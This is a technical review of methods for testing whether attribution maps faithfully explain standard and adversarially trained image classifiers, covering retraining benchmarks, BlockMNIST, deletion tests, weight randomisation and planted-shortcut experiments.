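If only one of two maps is faithful, the difference between them is weak evidence about the features each model learned. Researchers therefore need to test each model's maps for faithfulness before drawing conclusions from the comparison. These tests also have flaws, some of which favour one kind of model over the other.

### Removing pixels and retraining

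The simplest test blanks out the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how much worse the network does. But blanking out pixels also hurts the network by making the pictures unlike its training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information about the label had therefore survived, and the original network failed mainly because the pictures were unfamiliar.

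Their alternative is called remove-and-retrain (ROAR):

1. Train a network and compute its map for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-ranked t% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training pictures, five times for each t.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures. The lower it is, the more information about the label the map had found.

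Hooker and colleagues checked the method on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 inputs carried information, using a ranking that put those four last. When they removed inputs in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so this worst possible ranking looked good. When they retrained it, accuracy held until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

On ImageNet and two other photograph collections, input gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking of the pixels. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector that doesn't use a network. Squaring the attribution values first, so that their sign didn't affect the ranking, made all three slightly better than random.

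### Comparing the top pixels with the bottom ones

Shah and colleagues adapted ROAR to test one assumption, that pixels with large gradients matter more to a prediction than pixels with small ones. Their version, DiffROAR, also has four steps:

1. Train a standard or robust network and rank each picture's pixels by the size of the input gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each picture, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
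3. Train new networks of the same architecture on each copy.
4. Subtract one accuracy from the other, averaging over five runs:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy(top k% kept) − accuracy(bottom k% kept)

If new networks reach 60% accuracy from the top tenth of the pixels and 45% from the bottom tenth, the score is +15 points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that the pixels with the largest gradients are less useful for predicting the label than those with the smallest.

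Standard ResNets had negative scores on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, whenever k was below about 40%. Robust ResNets had positive scores, which rose with the perturbation budget. The pattern was similar for three other architectures trained on CIFAR-10. At k = 20%, standard training gave scores of about −5, 2 and 1 points for DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 and VGG-11, while ℓ∞ training with a budget of 6/255 gave about 15 for each.

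On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, small fully connected networks had positive scores even after standard training, though robust ones scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10%. On Fashion-MNIST, the standard networks' maps did about as well as a random ranking. Changing the learning rate and other retraining settings made little difference, and gradients of the loss gave similar results to gradients of the logit.

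These results are evidence against treating the speckle in a standard ResNet's map as a list of the features the network uses. They are weaker evidence that robust maps are faithful, because DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the pixels left after masking.

### A dataset with a known answer

To test maps against a known answer, Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each picture has two 28 × 28 blocks, stacked vertically in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The null block contains the same square patch of straight and slanted lines for both labels.

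Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, so they must have used the digit, since only the digit carries information about the label. Setting the whole null block to zero also left the predicted label unchanged on almost every picture. But the standard networks' input gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. The result was the same for a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network, for other pairs of digits, and for a version with all ten digits.

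Shah and colleagues suspected that the standard maps marked the null block because other pictures have a digit in that position, an effect they call feature leakage. As a control, they trained standard networks on BlockMNIST-Top, where the digit is always in the upper block. The gradients of these networks marked the digit and left the null block dark, which is consistent with the hypothesis. Both datasets have the same digits and the same patch, so the patch itself can't be why the gradients marked the null block. Noise left over from the random starting weights was another possible cause, but gradients before and after training were uncorrelated.

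Five other attribution methods showed the same leak as input gradients. On standard networks, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the score back through the network layer by layer) all marked the null block. None of them did so on robust networks.

Occlusion covers a small patch and records how much the score changes. If it marks the null block, covering part of that block must have changed the score. The null block may therefore affect the standard networks' scores without changing their predicted labels. Measuring the change in the logits as well as in the labels would show how much of the leak is an error in the map.

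Leakage does not always occur when the deciding object moves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* describes a ResNet-18 trained on pairs of small photographs in random order, such as an espresso beside a baboon. The label depended only on the photograph from one group of classes. In the examples shown, this standard network's gradient map marked the espresso and not the baboon. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, and its two photographs came from different classes, so it may have needed less information about position. These few maps can't establish how common leakage is, but they show that BlockMNIST's result may not carry over to every dataset.

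### The ten-coordinate example

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the task. Each input has d blocks. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by the label, +1 or −1. Every block also contains weak noise, and blocks in the second half contain only noise.

The theorem concerns infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Earlier work had shown that if gradient descent converges for such a network, it reaches a largest-margin classifier, one whose lowest score for the correct label is as high as possible. Shah and colleagues proved that when the noise is weak enough, at least one largest-margin classifier has a gradient with the same nonzero size on every block in the first half and zero on every block in the second. This gradient shows where the pattern can appear, but not where it is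 in the current input. The theorem doesn't rule out other largest-margin classifiers with better maps.

Their experiments used ten blocks of one coordinate each, with no noise. An input with label +1 might be

x = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

Standard networks with 10,000 hidden units classified every input correctly, but their gradients weighted the first five coordinates equally. The gradients of networks trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.35 marked only the coordinate that held the 1.

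A little arithmetic suggests why. The score x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ equals the label for every input, and its gradient is 1 on each of the first five coordinates. An adversary who subtracts 0.35 from each of them lowers the score from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, so the prediction becomes wrong. A robust classifier can avoid this by replacing each of the five terms with

r(t) = ReLU(t − 0.35) − ReLU(−t − 0.35)

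which is zero whenever t lies between −0.35 and 0.35. Under the same attack, the third coordinate still contributes 0.30 and the others contribute nothing, so the prediction stays right. On the unaltered input, the gradient is now 1 on the third coordinate and 0 everywhere else.

Both gradients are correct derivatives. Small changes at the empty positions affect the first classifier's score but not the second's. But a reader who takes the first map to show what produced this prediction will be wrong about four of the five marked coordinates. Adversarial training removed the leak by making the classifier insensitive to weak signals in the wrong place, without changing the feature behind the correct answer.

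Multiplying the gradient by the input would also remove the leak here, because the empty coordinates are zero. That doesn't help with BlockMNIST, where the null block contains visible lines, or with photographs, where hardly any region is blank.

### What retraining measures

DiffROAR uses the original network only to rank the pixels, and new networks do all the classifying. Shah and colleagues consider this the method's main limitation. The method assumes that networks trained on the altered pictures learn the same features as the original. This assumption is least safe when the data contain a shortcut. Suppose a network recognises ducks by the bill and ignores the water, but its map wrongly marks the water. If ducks always appear on water, a new network trained only on the marked pixels can still label the pictures correctly, so the unfaithful map will pass the test.

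An edge detector can also pass, since outlines contain a lot of information about the label. Robust networks' gradients tend to follow edges, so part of their advantage in DiffROAR could come from edges being informative to any network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that a standard Swin transformer's gradients were larger in flat areas. If standard ResNets behave similarly, keeping their top pixels would preserve the least informative parts of the picture, which might help explain their negative scores. Computing DiffROAR for a Sobel filter would give a baseline that a robust network's map should beat.

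Redundancy causes the opposite error. If a duck's bill and feet identify it equally well, a new network trained with the bill blanked out can use the feet instead, so accuracy hardly changes even if the original network used only the bill. Schwenke and Atzmueller therefore prefer to remove the lowest-ranked inputs first. A good ranking should then preserve accuracy for as long as possible, whether or not the inputs are redundant.

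The pattern of removed pixels also affects the ROAR score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two kinds of random removal on photographs of birds. New networks trained with half of each picture removed reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single rectangle. The rectangle would score far better under ROAR, even though neither kind of removal used any information about a network.

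A proof that a better ROAR score needn't mean a better map uses images of two pixels. Each pixel is randomly 0 or 1, and the label equals the first pixel. One attribution method ranks the pixels by their importance to the given model, so the top pixel is sometimes the first and sometimes the second. Another method ranks the first pixel higher for every model. Removing the top-ranked pixel always destroys all information about the label under the second method, but only sometimes under the first. ROAR therefore gives a better score to the second method, although its ranking contains no information about the model.

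Blurring a map has a similar effect because it turns scattered pixels into patches. It can't add information about the network, yet Song and colleagues found that Gaussian blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This matters for robust models because their maps often look more coherent. DiffROAR reduces the problem by comparing top pixels with bottom ones, but removes it only if the two sets are about equally patchy. Blurring both models' maps by the same amount and repeating the test would show how much the difference depends on patchiness.

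### Filling the holes less conspicuously

The shape of the holes can reveal the label. For example, if the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, a correct map puts the holes on the object's side, and a new network can infer the label from their position. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks that showed only which pixels a map had selected. For one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy without seeing any pixel values, compared with 85% for full pictures.

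DiffROAR can have this problem too, because the pixels it keeps form a visible pattern. When those pixels trace a dog's outline, the outline alone may identify the dog. Shah and colleagues found the same CIFAR-10 results when they filled the gaps with random noise instead of zeros, but noise can also be easy to tell apart from the rest of the picture.

Rong and colleagues propose a less conspicuous way to fill in missing pixels. They replace each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving each of the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones 1/12. If some neighbours are also missing, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They then add a little noise to keep networks from recognising the filled pixels by their smoothness.

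With this filling, retraining becomes largely unnecessary. Eight attribution methods ranked similarly with and without it, with a rank correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. The rankings from the two removal orders also agreed more, with their correlation rising from about 0 to about 0.6. The version without retraining, called remove-and-debias (ROAD), took less than 1% of ROAR's computing time.

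ROAD's greater advantage for comparing standard and robust models is that it tests the original network, whereas DiffROAR depends on new ones. Bhusal and colleagues applied ROAD to their networks for Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. The maps of adversarially trained networks typically scored better than those of standard ones, which agrees with the DiffROAR results.

This test isn't conclusive, though, because a network that fails whenever any pixels go missing would also appear to have a good map. Researchers could measure that general fragility by repeating the test with pixels in random order, then subtract it for each network. ROAD also favors patches, since blurring improved its scores in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

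### Scores that follow confidence

Deletion and insertion are two common tests that use the original network and don't disguise the missing pixels. Deletion blanks out pixels from most to least important and records the label's probability after each step. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the pixels in the same order, recording the same probability. The score for each test is the area under its probability curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion if the map is good.

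Nourelahi and colleagues applied both tests to nine attribution methods and twelve networks trained on ImageNet. Ten of the networks were standard and robust versions of five architectures. The other two were ResNet-50s trained with AdvProp, which trains on both unaltered and attacked pictures. For every type of attribution method, robust networks did better on deletion and standard networks on insertion.

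The contradiction arises because the two networks differ in confidence. A smaller area under the curve is better on deletion, and a larger one is better on insertion. Suppose the probability of the label falls in a straight line to zero as pixels disappear, starting at 0.89 for a standard network and 0.56 for a robust one. The areas are 0.445 and 0.28, so the robust network looks better on deletion. If the probabilities rise in a straight line from zero to the same values on insertion, the areas are the same and the standard network looks better, even though both maps could be equally good.

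Across networks, average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average deletion score. For individual pictures, the correlation was 0.78. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either test to compare models whose confidence differs. Dividing each curve by the probability on the complete picture makes both areas in the example 0.5. This corrects for the starting point but not for differences in how the models respond to blank pixels, so a comparison with random removal is still necessary.

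### Better localisation, but only for some methods

Nourelahi and colleagues also tested whether the maps highlighted the main object. In the pointing game, a map succeeds if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box people drew around the object. For a stricter test, they drew a second box around the map's bright region and counted the map as successful if the two boxes' overlap was more than half of the area they cover together. They used only images with a single human-drawn box that covered at most half of the image, because almost any map can succeed on a very large object.

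Robust networks did significantly better on both tests when the maps came from input gradients, integrated gradients or SHAP. They did not differ significantly from standard networks with Grad-CAM, its predecessor CAM, or four perturbation methods, which cover or blur parts of the picture and measure the effect on the prediction.

If robust networks relied much more on the main object, perturbation methods should show it too, because they measure how a network responds to losing whole regions. They show no difference, which suggests that much of the improvement in gradient maps comes from the gradients and not from a change in which regions matter. This result doesn't rule out a smaller change, or a change from one part of the object to another. Another limitation is that perturbed pictures are unfamiliar to the networks. Restricting the test to correctly labelled pictures doesn't explain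 the pattern, since 2,000 randomly chosen pictures gave similar results.

Lower confidence probably doesn't explain the better localisation. The AdvProp networks were as confident as the standard ResNet-50 (0.90 and 0.91, compared with 0.89), but their localisation scores, averaged over the nine methods, fell between those of the standard and the robust ResNet-50.

Both tests measure localisation, which is different from faithfulness. If a network relies on the background, a faithful map of it should fail both tests. A method that always marked the largest animal would do well, even though we would learn nothing about the network from it.

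### A case study in breast MRI

Even for a single network, the result of a faithfulness test can depend on what replaces the removed patches. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven attribution methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches by replacing them with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, or by attention masking, which excludes the patches from the transformer's calculation.

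The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
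| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method is within 0.01 of random removal, and HiResCAM looks slightly worse than random. All three methods are clearly better than random with attention masking. The black and white patches had values outside the range of the test scans, so the transformer was probably reacting more to the strange patches than to the missing tissue.

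Grad-CAM had one of the two best deletion scores when it explained a single class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over all three classes, its score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random.

The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, and the study has no robust model. But if black patches can hide the difference between a good map and a random one, they can also distort a comparison between two networks that respond differently to them. Convolutional networks such as ResNets have no equivalent of attention masking, so researchers should try several replacements for the removed patches and check that the result holds for each.

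### Randomising the weights

A map can't explain a network if it stays the same when the network changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tests this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and comparing the maps before and after. It randomises all layers at once, in a cascade from the output back towards the input, or one at a time while the other layers stay trained. A linear classifier's gradient always passes because it consists of the weights.

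The check can reject a good method. In ordinary MNIST pictures, the digit is the only thing present, so even a random network's map may mark it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* avoids this problem with a task in which half the digits are missing their lower half and the network must recognise the damaged ones. The correct map then differs from a random network's map, and guided backpropagation passes the check.

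Passing the check is weak evidence that a map is faithful. It shows that the map depends on the network's weights, but that dependence could have little to do with the prediction. Input gradients, for example, pass on standard networks, yet on BlockMNIST they mark a block that doesn't affect the label. Running the check on both a standard and a robust network can expose a method that merely reproduces the input image, but it can't show which network has the more faithful map.

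### Which test supports which claim

| Claim | Test | Necessary control |
|---|---|---|
| The map depends on what the network learned | Randomise the weights | A task in which a random network's map should look different |
| The marked pixels are informative about the label | DiffROAR | An edge detector, and equally blurred maps |
| This network relies on the marked pixels | ROAD, or deletion with several replacements | Random removal from the same network, with scores relative to its initial confidence |
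| The map marks the object | Pointing game or overlap of boxes | A map that doesn't depend on the network |
| One network's maps are more faithful than another's | A dataset with a known answer, such as BlockMNIST | Changes in logits as well as labels when the irrelevant part disappears |
| Two networks use different features | Interventions on the features themselves | Several seeds for each kind of training |

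To compare a standard and a robust ResNet trained on photographs, a researcher can start by running ROAD on each network, removing pixels in the order given by its own map, by the other network's map and at random. If the robust network's map identifies the pixels that matter to the standard network better than the standard network's own map does, the standard map is a poor guide to that network, and the visible difference between the maps is little evidence that the networks use different features. If each network instead loses the most confidence when the pixels its own map ranks highest are removed, the maps probably do reflect a difference in which pixels the networks use. The researcher can then test whether the maps reveal a planted shortcut that the network is known to rely on.

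## Checking whether the maps can reveal a known shortcut

Someone comparing a standard with a robust model usually hopes the maps will show, for example, that one of them relies on the water behind the ducks. To test whether maps can support such a conclusion, researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm by intervention that the network uses it, and check whether the map shows it. They need to do this for both models, because a method that finds the shortcut in one may miss it in the other.

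The intervention is necessary because planting a pattern guarantees only that it correlates with the label in the data. A network may still ignore a red square that appears in every duck picture. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses "shortcut" only for a correlation that a model bases its decisions on. Standard and robust models may also differ in whether they learn a planted pattern. According to the meta-review of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (NeurIPS 2020), robust models tend to pick up planted patterns that agree with the label more than standard ones do. If only one model has learned the shortcut, the other's map should not show it.

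### A tag, stripes and a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran this check on three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays and identifying dog breeds. They tied one of three signals (a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to a single class.

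To measure reliance, they added the signal to pictures that lacked it and that the network had not assigned to the class tied to the signal. They then recorded how often the prediction switched to that class. They counted a network as relying on the signal if this "spurious score" was above 0.85. Their comparison networks scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

The table shows the structural similarity between maps of pictures containing the signal and an ideal map that marks only the signal. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

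| Method | Bone age, tag used | Bone age, tag ignored | Dogs, tag used | Dogs, tag ignored | Bone age, blur used | Dogs, blur used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

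The maps showed the tag fairly well and the blur badly, but they also showed the tag when the network ignored it. On dogs, the input gradient matched the tag better in networks that ignored it than in networks that relied on it. A bright tag on the map was therefore poor evidence that the network used the tag.

Some of this similarity may come from the measure itself. The ideal map is black except at the tag, so an all-black map would match it over most of the picture. Robust models' sparse maps could score well for the same reason, so the baselines should include an all-black map.

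A user who doesn't know about the tag may inspect only pictures without it. On such pictures, the similarity between maps from networks that used the tag and maps from networks that ignored it was 0.32 to 0.42, or 0.64 to 0.75 with guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal. The lower figures mean that the maps differed, but without comparing pairs of networks that both ignored the tag, we can't rule out that some of the difference came from random seeds.

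They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a planted signal, the median rating was 4 when participants saw only predictions and 3 when they also saw SmoothGrad maps, even if they knew about the possible signals in advance. The maps made people less confident in the faulty classifiers but did not lead them to reject them. The median fell to 2 only with TCAV, which tests a network's sensitivity to a concept the user chooses, and only among participants who knew what to look for.

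All these networks had standard training. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that some of their own results may be due to the problems Shah and colleagues found in standard models' gradients. That is a good reason to repeat the experiment with robust models.

### Maps that mark a harmless watermark

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, studied false alarms with a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the data. The watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. For networks trained on the first version, AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was equally common in both classes,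 which confirms that these networks had learned the shortcut.

The maps hardly distinguished these networks from the others. Whichever data a network had trained on, all five attribution methods gave pixels in the watermarked area about twice the average attribution when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio of the area's attribution to the average, while whether training had tied the watermark to a class or spread it evenly explained 2% or 3%. An edge filter also marked the watermark.

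When the colour code was reversed so that high numbers meant dark pixels, the pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate. But with Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the watermark now lowered the area's attribution instead of raising it. The same reversal occurred with integrated gradients for two of the three kinds of training. These maps evidently depended partly on how brightness was encoded as numbers.

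But maps that marked the watermark were not always wrong. Networks trained without the watermark did worse when it appeared on half the pictures, with AUROC falling from 0.90 to 0.87, so it did affect their scores. Networks trained with watermarks spread evenly across the classes did about equally well with and without them, but may have used the watermarked pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal beneath. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor. A faithful map could mark it even though it carries no information about the label.

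False alarms are not inevitable, however. *SoK* (2023), an evaluation of planted patterns in image classifiers, reports that the heatmaps of unaffected ResNet and VGG networks stayed the same when the pattern appeared, while those of networks trained to respond to the pattern shifted towards it. Researchers have to measure how often false alarms occur for each combination of network, method and pattern.

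### Sixteen methods and an edge detector

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of methods in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They trained a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 to give a chosen wrong label whenever a picture contained a particular patch, such as a smiley face. They then applied 16 attribution methods to 100 pictures with patches and calculated the correlation between each map and the patch's true location.

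Only occlusion consistently beat a simple edge detector. The input gradient, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation and Shapley value sampling beat it modestly on average. All of these except the input gradient are perturbation methods. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did not beat it. The edge detector did well even though Casper and colleagues had blurred the patches' edges during training to keep the networks from relying on sharp borders.

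Occlusion may not outperform the other methods on other shortcuts, because it works poorly for very small features, very large ones and combinations of features. Casper and colleagues also warn that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find.

Their measure would penalise sparse maps, which matters for robust models. A patch 64 pixels wide covers about 8% of a 224 × 224 picture. If a map marks 1% of the picture's pixels equally, all inside the patch, its correlation with the patch's location is only 0.34, even though a user could easily find the patch from the map. Structural similarity can favour a sparse map and correlation can penalise it, so the two measures could give different results when comparing standard and robust models. Clark and colleagues' ratio, the average attribution in the area divided by the average over the picture, avoids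 both problems.

The rate of misses can also vary between types of network. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022), maps for transformers clearly marked a planted patch, but the brightest region in maps for convolutional networks did not include the patch, even when the patch had changed the prediction. The transformer maps used attention weights, which convolutional networks lack, so the attribution method may explain some of the difference.

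### Shortcuts that are absent from the picture

A network that has learned to associate a patch with sheep may also treat a missing patch as evidence against a sheep. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) added a red square to the bottom right corner of training pictures of sheep, but not of cows. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pictures often mislabelled sheep without the square as cows. For one such sheep, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the animal. The map didn't reveal the square's role because the picture didn't contain a square.

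Bacha and George looked for the cause in the training pictures instead. Their method, training feature attribution, first measures how similarly a training picture and the test picture would change the network's weights θ:

S = cos(∇θL(training picture), ∇θL(test picture))

A small training step on the training picture should lower the loss on the test picture if S is positive and raise it if S is negative. The derivative of S with respect to each pixel of the training picture shows which parts of that picture affect S most. For the mislabelled sheep, the most influential training pictures showed sheep with the red square, and the maps of those pictures highlighted the square.

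To check the method, researchers kept only some of the pixels in influential CIFAR-10 pictures and took one more training step on each picture. Keeping the top 10% of pixels reduced the loss on the test picture by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for a random 10%.

They also trained networks on dogs, ships and cars, adding a patch to between 0% and 100% of the dog pictures. As this share rose, the networks mislabelled more ships with added patches, and more of the highest-scoring training pixels lay inside the patch. But the test pictures all contained the patch, so the evidence about pictures without it comes mainly from the sheep example. Anyone applying the method to a robust model must also choose between the unaltered training pictures and the attacked versions that the model trained on.

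*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) also found the problem with absent features. The researchers randomly reassigned the pictures' labels and then altered only the pictures in one of the new classes, so only the alteration could predict the label. Even for networks with over 95% accuracy, no method consistently gave the altered area nearly all the attribution. The paper warns that maps may mislead people about predictions that depend on the absence of a signal.

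Counterfactual images, which are pictures altered until the network favours another label, can reveal a shortcut even when the original picture doesn't contain it. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), changing pictures towards "granny smith", a kind of apple, produced watermark text. A manual check found watermarks on 90 of the 1,300 training pictures for that class, 53 of them from the same photo agency.

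### What a map of locations leaves out

Other features that share a location can produce the same map, just as a cat's texture and shape can. Suppose a picture is a strip of four pixels. One classifier computes the score x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, and another computes x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄. The first responds to overall brightness, while the second responds to fine stripes and ignores any change that brightens all four pixels equally. Their gradients are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), so the maps of their absolute values are identical.

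Colour information is also lost when software combines the three channels into one number. A classifier that relies on red and one that relies on blue can then have the same map. Keeping the signs and channels preserves these distinctions in linear examples, but with a deep network, a reader would still have to work out the pattern from thousands of values. Texture is just as hard to read from a map because it depends on how neighbouring pixels vary together.

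Clark and colleagues tested a shortcut with no specific location in the image by darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. The networks received lightness as a separate channel, so the maps could in principle have shown that it mattered. AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class, so the networks had relied on it. But for every attribution method except deconvolution, the share of attribution given to lightness depended mainly on how bright the test picture was, regardless of what the network had learned.

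Comparing models may reveal more about such diffuse shortcuts than inspecting maps one at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) ranks the regions of many images by attribution for three networks: the one being tested, one trained on balanced data, and one that predicts the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex. The tested network may be using the attribute if its ranking is closer to the attribute predictor's than the balanced network's ranking is. This can work even when people can't see the relevant cue, but researchers must already suspect a particular attribute, and similar rankings don't prove that the network relies on it.

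### Counting hits and false alarms

To calibrate a comparison between standard and robust models, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. For each training objective, train several networks on data where a patch predicts one class, and several where it is equally common in all classes.
2. Add the patch to pictures without it and record how often the prediction switches to the tied class. Use this result, and not the training data, to decide which networks rely on the patch. Report networks with intermediate scores separately.
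3. Make maps for the tied class on pictures with and without the patch. Count the patch as marked if its average attribution, relative to the whole picture, exceeds a threshold fixed in advance and set above the edge detector's score.
4. Count hits, misses and false alarms separately for standard and robust networks.
5. Repeat with a diffuse signal such as a blur, and show some maps to people who don't know what the signal is.

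The table gives invented results for 20 networks of each kind that rely on the patch and 20 that don't.

| Result | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Hit: relies on the patch, map marks it | 16 | 12 |
| Miss: relies on the patch, map doesn't mark it | 4 | 8 |
| False alarm: ignores the patch, map marks it | 14 | 2 |
| Ignores the patch, map doesn't mark it | 6 | 18 |

The standard networks' maps reveal more of the shortcuts, but a marked patch in one of these maps is weak evidence that the network relies on it. Only 16 of the 30 standard networks whose maps mark the patch rely on it, compared with 12 of 14 robust networks. Reporting only hits would make the standard networks' maps look better. As in the comparison of seeds, these figures count networks, not pictures.

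No published study appears to have run this whole procedure on matched standard and robust models. Shah and colleagues came closest with BlockMNIST, but the deciding feature was the digit itself, so the experiment did not test whether either model's maps can expose a shortcut in photographs.

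## Testing whether robust models prefer shape to texture

The attribution maps of robust models often trace an object's outline, which suggests that these models recognise objects by shape. Shape here means the arrangement of an object's contours and parts, while texture means a fine pattern that repeats across a surface, such as fur or bark. If standard models rely mainly on texture and robust ones on shape, adversarial training has changed the features that the models use, not only how their gradients look.

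Outlines in a gradient map can't establish that a robust model prefers shape to texture. Texture usually changes where an object ends, so a network that compares textures may also respond most strongly at the outline. Edges inside a texture, such as a tabby's stripes, can also have large gradients, and ℓ∞ training favours sparse gradients whatever feature they belong to.

A strip of four pixels shows how a map can mark an outline without the classifier using shape. Suppose the score adds up the squared differences between neighbours:

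S = (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)² + (x₃ − x₄)²

For the strip (0, 0, 1, 1), the gradient is (0, −2, 2, 0), so the map marks only the edge in the middle. But the strip (0, 1, 1, 1) has its edge in a different place and gets the same score of 1. The classifier measures how much contrast the strip contains, as a crude texture detector might, regardless of where the edge is. Finding out whether a network uses shape requires changing the shape or the texture and checking how the output changes.

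### Stylised, saturated and shuffled pictures

Tianyuan Zhang and Zhanxing Zhu made the first systematic attempt to test whether robust models prefer shape to texture in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and Caltech-256 (larger photographs in 257 categories). For each dataset, they trained nine robust networks, one standard network and one "underfit" network. The underfit network had standard training but was only about as accurate as the robust networks, to control for their lower accuracy.

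They began with SmoothGrad maps. In their examples, the robust networks' maps were sparse and followed the object's contours, while the standard networks' maps were noisy. This difference remained when they altered the images, even when an image was almost pure black and white.

They then measured accuracy after three alterations:

- Stylising repaints a photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which replaces most textures but keeps the overall layout.
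- Saturation pushes every pixel value towards black or white, which removes texture and sharpens contours. At level 8, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.83, and at level 1,024 it becomes almost 1.
- Patch shuffling cuts the picture into a grid and rearranges the pieces, which destroys the overall shape but keeps the texture inside each piece.

The table gives results for Caltech-256. The last three columns count only pictures that the network labelled correctly before the alteration.

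| Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Stylised | Saturated (1,024) | Shuffled (4 × 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 51.5% |
| Underfit | 69.0% | 9.8% | 23.1% | 33.4% |
| Robust, ℓ∞ budget 1/255 | 79.1% | 22.1% | 34.8% | 35.0% |
| Robust, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 66.4% | 19.8% | 51.9% | 20.1% |

Zhang and Zhu conclude that robust networks rely more on shape and less on texture. Their best evidence comes from tests on saturated images. The more robust network still correctly classified 52% of the images it had labeled correctly before saturation, compared with 23% for an underfit network, so low accuracy doesn't explain the difference. On Tiny ImageNet the gap was slightly wider, at 34% against 3%.

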